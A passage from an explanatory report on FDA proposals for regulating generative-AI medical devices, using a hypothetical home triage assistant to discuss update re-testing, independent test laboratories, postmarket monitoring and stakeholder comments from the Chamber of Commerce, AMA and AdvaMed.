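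The choice of comparison can decide whether the assistant passes. Suppose it recognises 90% of emergencies, nurses on an advice line recognise 94%, and people deciding alone at home recognise 75%. It would be a poor replacement for the nurses but a large improvement for someone with no advice line to call. A shared test should compare the assistant with both groups, because a health system that employs triage nurses and one that has none face different decisions.

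### Re-testing after updates

The premarket results would become a baseline. After a change, the company would repeat the tests and check that the assistant still met the thresholds. The FDA is considering controls ranging from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorisation before the update. A predetermined change control plan, like the one NHS England's team wrote for its summariser, could cover expected changes without a new submission.

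Updates by the foundation model's developer are the hard case, because the triage company may not control them or even know about them. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could address this. The company could insist on advance notice and continued use of the old version until it has tested the new one. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes.

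Even a planned re-test can be hard to interpret. Suppose the old version recognised 285 of 300 test emergencies and the new one recognises 279, missing ten that the old one caught and catching four that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 18% of the time. The company would need to set a rule beforehand for whether such a result blocks the update. Doctors could also review the ten new failures for a pattern that the total would hide, such as all ten involving women with heart attacks.

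#### A confidential file on the foundation model

The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a foundation model's developer would send confidential information about the model directly to the agency. Device companies could refer to the file in their applications with the developer's permission. It could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, safeguards, and commitments to give notice of updates. Reviewers would not need the same explanation from 20 device companies, some of which don't have the information.

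Submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose such details. Device companies could create an incentive by preferring models with a file, if the file shortened their reviews. Hospitals would gain less because they could not read the file, so a commitment to announce updates would be more useful to them in a public document.

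### Whether the FDA has already cleared a generative AI device

Reports conflict on whether any regulated device already uses generative AI. Innolitics states that the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025 (K253281). MedTech Dive, writing after the discussion paper came out, reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The specific clearance is better evidence than the general statement, which may have overlooked or excluded it because of how the product works. Innolitics describes UpDoc's language model as doing a narrow job under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol controls the medical part. The FDA appears to have cleared a device containing a language model, but this clearance does not show that the agency would accept one whose model generates its own medical advice.

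The design also avoids much of the testing problem. Testers can check a fixed protocol by trying each combination of inputs, then check separately that the conversation collects those inputs correctly. The triage company could do the same by having its model interview the user and using fixed rules to select the advice. The assistant would be easier to test but worse at handling symptoms its rules don't cover.

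The UpDoc clearance may influence policy before the FDA issues any guidance. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Later applicants could cite UpDoc as a predicate for similar products.

### Whether independent bodies could run the tests

The FDA's questions about outside organisations are the part of its proposal most relevant to a shared evaluation pipeline. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep held-back test sets, conduct or assess parts of the testing, and provide expert graders. They might also develop testing tools for the FDA to qualify or standards for it to recognise.

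Different organisations could do these jobs. For triage assistants, a society of emergency doctors could write the cases and decide how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable to catch one more emergency. A laboratory could keep the cases secret and run the software on them, while doctors with no ties to the companies graded the difficult answers. Dividing the work this way would mean that the society didn't need computing staff and the laboratory didn't have to decide what good emergency care is.

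Every triage product would then be tested on the same cases. Innolitics likens this to a common exam that would replace each company's separate test set and give FDA reviewers comparable scores. A central laboratory could also limit how many times a company takes the test. Suppose a company submitted 20 versions of its assistant, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a test of 500 cases. If chance affected each version's score independently, the best score would average about 92.5%. A company that tests its own product can make all 20 attempts and report only the last.

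Developers would also have a reason to pay, which they lacked when BeeKeeperAI opened. If the FDA accepted a laboratory's test result as part of an application, the test would replace work the developer had to do anyway.

#### Two existing FDA programmes as models

The FDA cites two of its programmes as possible models. In one, the Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment (ASCA), accredited laboratories test devices against FDA-recognised standards, mainly for electrical safety and for whether materials harm the body. The manufacturer pays the laboratory and sends the FDA a summary of the results, which reviewers generally accept without a full report. The FDA can remove a laboratory from the scheme.

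Under a scheme like ASCA, a public agency would choose the testers, which would avoid the objection to private control of CHAI's laboratories. But ASCA depends on detailed standards for running each test, and none exists for triage conversations, so accrediting laboratories before writing one would repeat CHAI's mistake.

The FDA also runs the Medical Device Development Tools programme, in which it qualifies a tool for a stated use after reviewing evidence that the tool measures what it should. Device companies can then use the tool without justifying it again in each application. A set of triage cases with its rubric could be such a tool, but its makers would have to validate it, which the makers of most medical benchmarks have not done.

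Qualification would also have limits. Cases that the FDA had qualified for adults writing in English would not be suitable for testing advice about a feverish baby. A secret test set needs new cases as guidelines change and old cases leak, and a full FDA review of every replacement would be slow. The agency could instead qualify the method for producing cases and require each new batch to be about as difficult as the last and to rank a few reference models in the same order.

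#### Who would see the scores

Hospitals and patients would benefit much less if only FDA reviewers saw the test results. Two studies that the FDA cites in support of assessing AI the way clinicians are assessed propose public reporting, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA or the laboratory could require companies to agree to publication before a test, as NIST does for face recognition. Otherwise a company could withdraw after a bad score and try another laboratory.

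NIST could hold the secret cases, and the medical societies could supply the doctors. The White House has already told NIST to work on health care standards, and as a government laboratory it has no product to sell. But it would need a budget for this work. The cost of its face recognition tests would be a misleading guide, because software can score millions of photographs without a doctor reading any of them.

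### Who should monitor a device after sale

The FDA describes three ways to monitor a device in use. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any important change. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Statistical checks could look for drift, such as a growing share of older users or a sudden fall in the number of people the assistant sends to hospital. The agency also asks whether software could supervise other software, and how to test the supervising software.

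The FDA has not decided who should do this work. Arnold & Porter lists clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies among those that might share it with manufacturers. The manufacturer knows which version of the device produced an answer, a hospital may know what happened to the patient, and a professional society can define what counts as a serious error. A standards body can make sure they all record the same event in the same way.

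Comments on the FDA's 2025 request about AI devices in real use depended largely on who would have to do the work. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold and medical groups thought manufacturers should be responsible for it, while device companies resisted new requirements. Both the medical groups and the companies have reasonable arguments, since a small clinic cannot employ a statistician for every product it buys and a manufacturer often cannot see whether a patient recovered.

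Dreyer's idea of duties for deployers would fit a product that a radiology department installs, but not the triage assistant, which people use at home and no hospital has deployed. US hospitals must already report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But if the assistant told someone with a heart attack to rest, the emergency doctors treating them later might never learn about the app.

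Insurers could help fill this gap by counting how many people were admitted to hospital within three days of the assistant advising them to stay at home. The manufacturer could give insurers a list of these people, with their consent. Sentinel's data partners already answer similar questions about drugs. Some admissions would be unavoidable, so the insurers would need a comparison group, such as people who had called a nurse line with the same symptoms. The FDA could define the query, and the manufacturer could pay for it.

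For products used in hospitals, it could work to make the manufacturer responsible for re-testing and for paying for the reviews, while hospitals supply outcomes in a standard form. A professional society could choose the cases for review, so that the manufacturer does not select its own evidence. The FDA's contract with ECRI may show how much of this work volunteer hospitals can manage. Spreading responsibility equally among all these parties would be risky, because each could assume that another was looking for errors.

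### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The most important question may be whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) if a company promises stronger monitoring later. Innolitics has argued for this since the advisory committee's 2024 meeting. It says a premarket study tests one version of a product on one population months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues through later updates and can find failures that nobody predicted.

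The UK's tests of the TORTUS scribe support the point about unpredictable failures, because the scribe's safeguard let through more out-of-scope text in real consultations than in virtual ones. Innolitics's argument can be sound even though the company would gain from the change, since it sells the kind of engineering that continuous monitoring requires.

The weakness of the trade is that monitoring finds errors after patients have suffered them, and it may find rare ones slowly. Suppose the triage assistant has a million conversations a year, 2% of them about emergencies, and misses 1% of those emergencies, or 200 a year. If clinicians review 1,000 random conversations a month, each month's sample will contain on average about 20 emergencies, 0.2 of them missed. The first missed emergency would take five months on average to appear in a sample, and by then the assistant would have missed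 about 83.

Reviewers could find many more missed emergencies by choosing conversations that mention symptoms such as chest pain or sudden weakness. If half of the 1,000 conversations were real emergencies, the sample would contain about five missed ones a month. This works only for failures that someone has thought of. A nightly benchmark has the same limit, because it can show that the assistant has become worse on the test cases but not that they leave out an important illness.

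Companies also have less reason to finish testing a product quickly once it is on sale. The FDA has approved some drugs on early evidence, provided that the manufacturer completes a further trial. Some of those trials ran years late, and in 2022 Congress let the agency require that such a trial be under way before approval. A similar rule for AI devices would require the monitoring system, outcome data and reviewers to be in place by the first day of sales, along with agreed error rates at which sales would stop.

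The trade makes most sense where errors do limited harm and someone notices them quickly. A tool that explains a skin cream to patients might qualify. Emergency triage at home is a poor candidate because errors can be fatal and hard to detect. A staged launch would reduce the danger. For example, the developer could first offer the assistant through health systems whose nurses call users back the next day.

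### Comments from business, doctors and others

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, and the advice in them varied widely (RAPS's *GenAI*). The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two-axis grid to plan evidence and manage risk, but does not want it to become a new system of device classes. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because companies and reviewers could otherwise place similar products differently. This criticism is fair, since a statement like "pain like yours usually needs urgent care" could be classed either as information, like "chest pain can be serious", or as a direction,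 like "call an ambulance now".

The Chamber also worries that if a small change in a product's description could greatly change its obligations, companies would design products around that boundary instead of for safety. The FDA's policy on cardiovascular risk scores already has such a boundary, a 24-hour limit. Requirements that rose gradually with risk would reduce this incentive, but they would also leave more room for disagreement between companies and their reviewers.

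The Chamber objects to any presumption that software for patients carries higher risk. It contrasts a tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is sound, but it gives little reason to consider the triage assistant lower risk, because nobody with medical training reviews its advice before a user decides to stay in bed.

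#### The argument over "competency"

The Chamber thinks "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability that software does not have. It would prefer to test particular tasks under the conditions of intended use, including gathering information and recognising when to escalate. Those two tasks are also among the FDA's ten elements, so part of the disagreement is about the name. The name still matters because a hospital might assume that a "competent" triage assistant could also advise on drug doses, as a competent doctor could. Early readers of ChatGPT's exam results made a similar assumption.

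The Chamber also wants the FDA to develop evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Companies know how their products fail, and their help would make the software and reporting formats easier to use. But the Chamber's members include device manufacturers and foundation model providers, whose products would be tested. They could reasonably help write the public rules if someone else chose the secret test cases and the pass mark.

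#### Positions on existing rules

The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has also called for risk-based oversight, with the stated aim of protecting patients while supporting responsible innovation in devices. Doctors and business thus agree that riskier devices should need more evidence. This is easy to agree on because it leaves open how much evidence an emergency triage tool needs and who must collect it.

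Views differ more on whether the FDA needs new methods. After the 2024 meeting, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The Consumer Technology Association took a middle position in an earlier letter, which asked the FDA to check first whether existing oversight covered these products but accepted that rules for older devices would probably need "meaningful adaptation".

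AdvaMed's argument is strongest for products like UpDoc's, in which a fixed protocol limits what the language model can do. It is weaker for the triage assistant. The FDA could review that product under its existing rules, but the company would choose the test cases, so reviewers could not directly compare its results with a competitor's. New authority would not fix this by itself, because someone would still have to write a common test. The FDA could start by qualifying one voluntary set of triage cases while it works out whether it needs new authority.

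#### Software outside the FDA's authority

The Chamber insists that the FDA decide whether a function is a device before applying the risk grid. A tool that only summarises records for doctors would then probably never be assessed on the grid. Arnold & Porter confirms that the discussion paper does not change existing policy on decision support. However, Crowell & Moring advises companies to re-examine documentation tools that also generate clinical content. A summary that lists a patient's warfarin is probably outside the FDA's authority, but adding advice to stop the drug could make the tool a device if the doctor cannot check the reasons for that advice.

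If a laboratory were already testing devices for the FDA, the hospital and other buyers could ask it to test summarisers too. The laboratory would need new cases, because recognising a heart attack in a conversation is a different task from finding an allergy in ten years of notes, but it could reuse its secure computers, procedures for keeping cases secret and perhaps some of its graders. Vendors would have no legal duty to take part, so buyers would have to require the test in their contracts.
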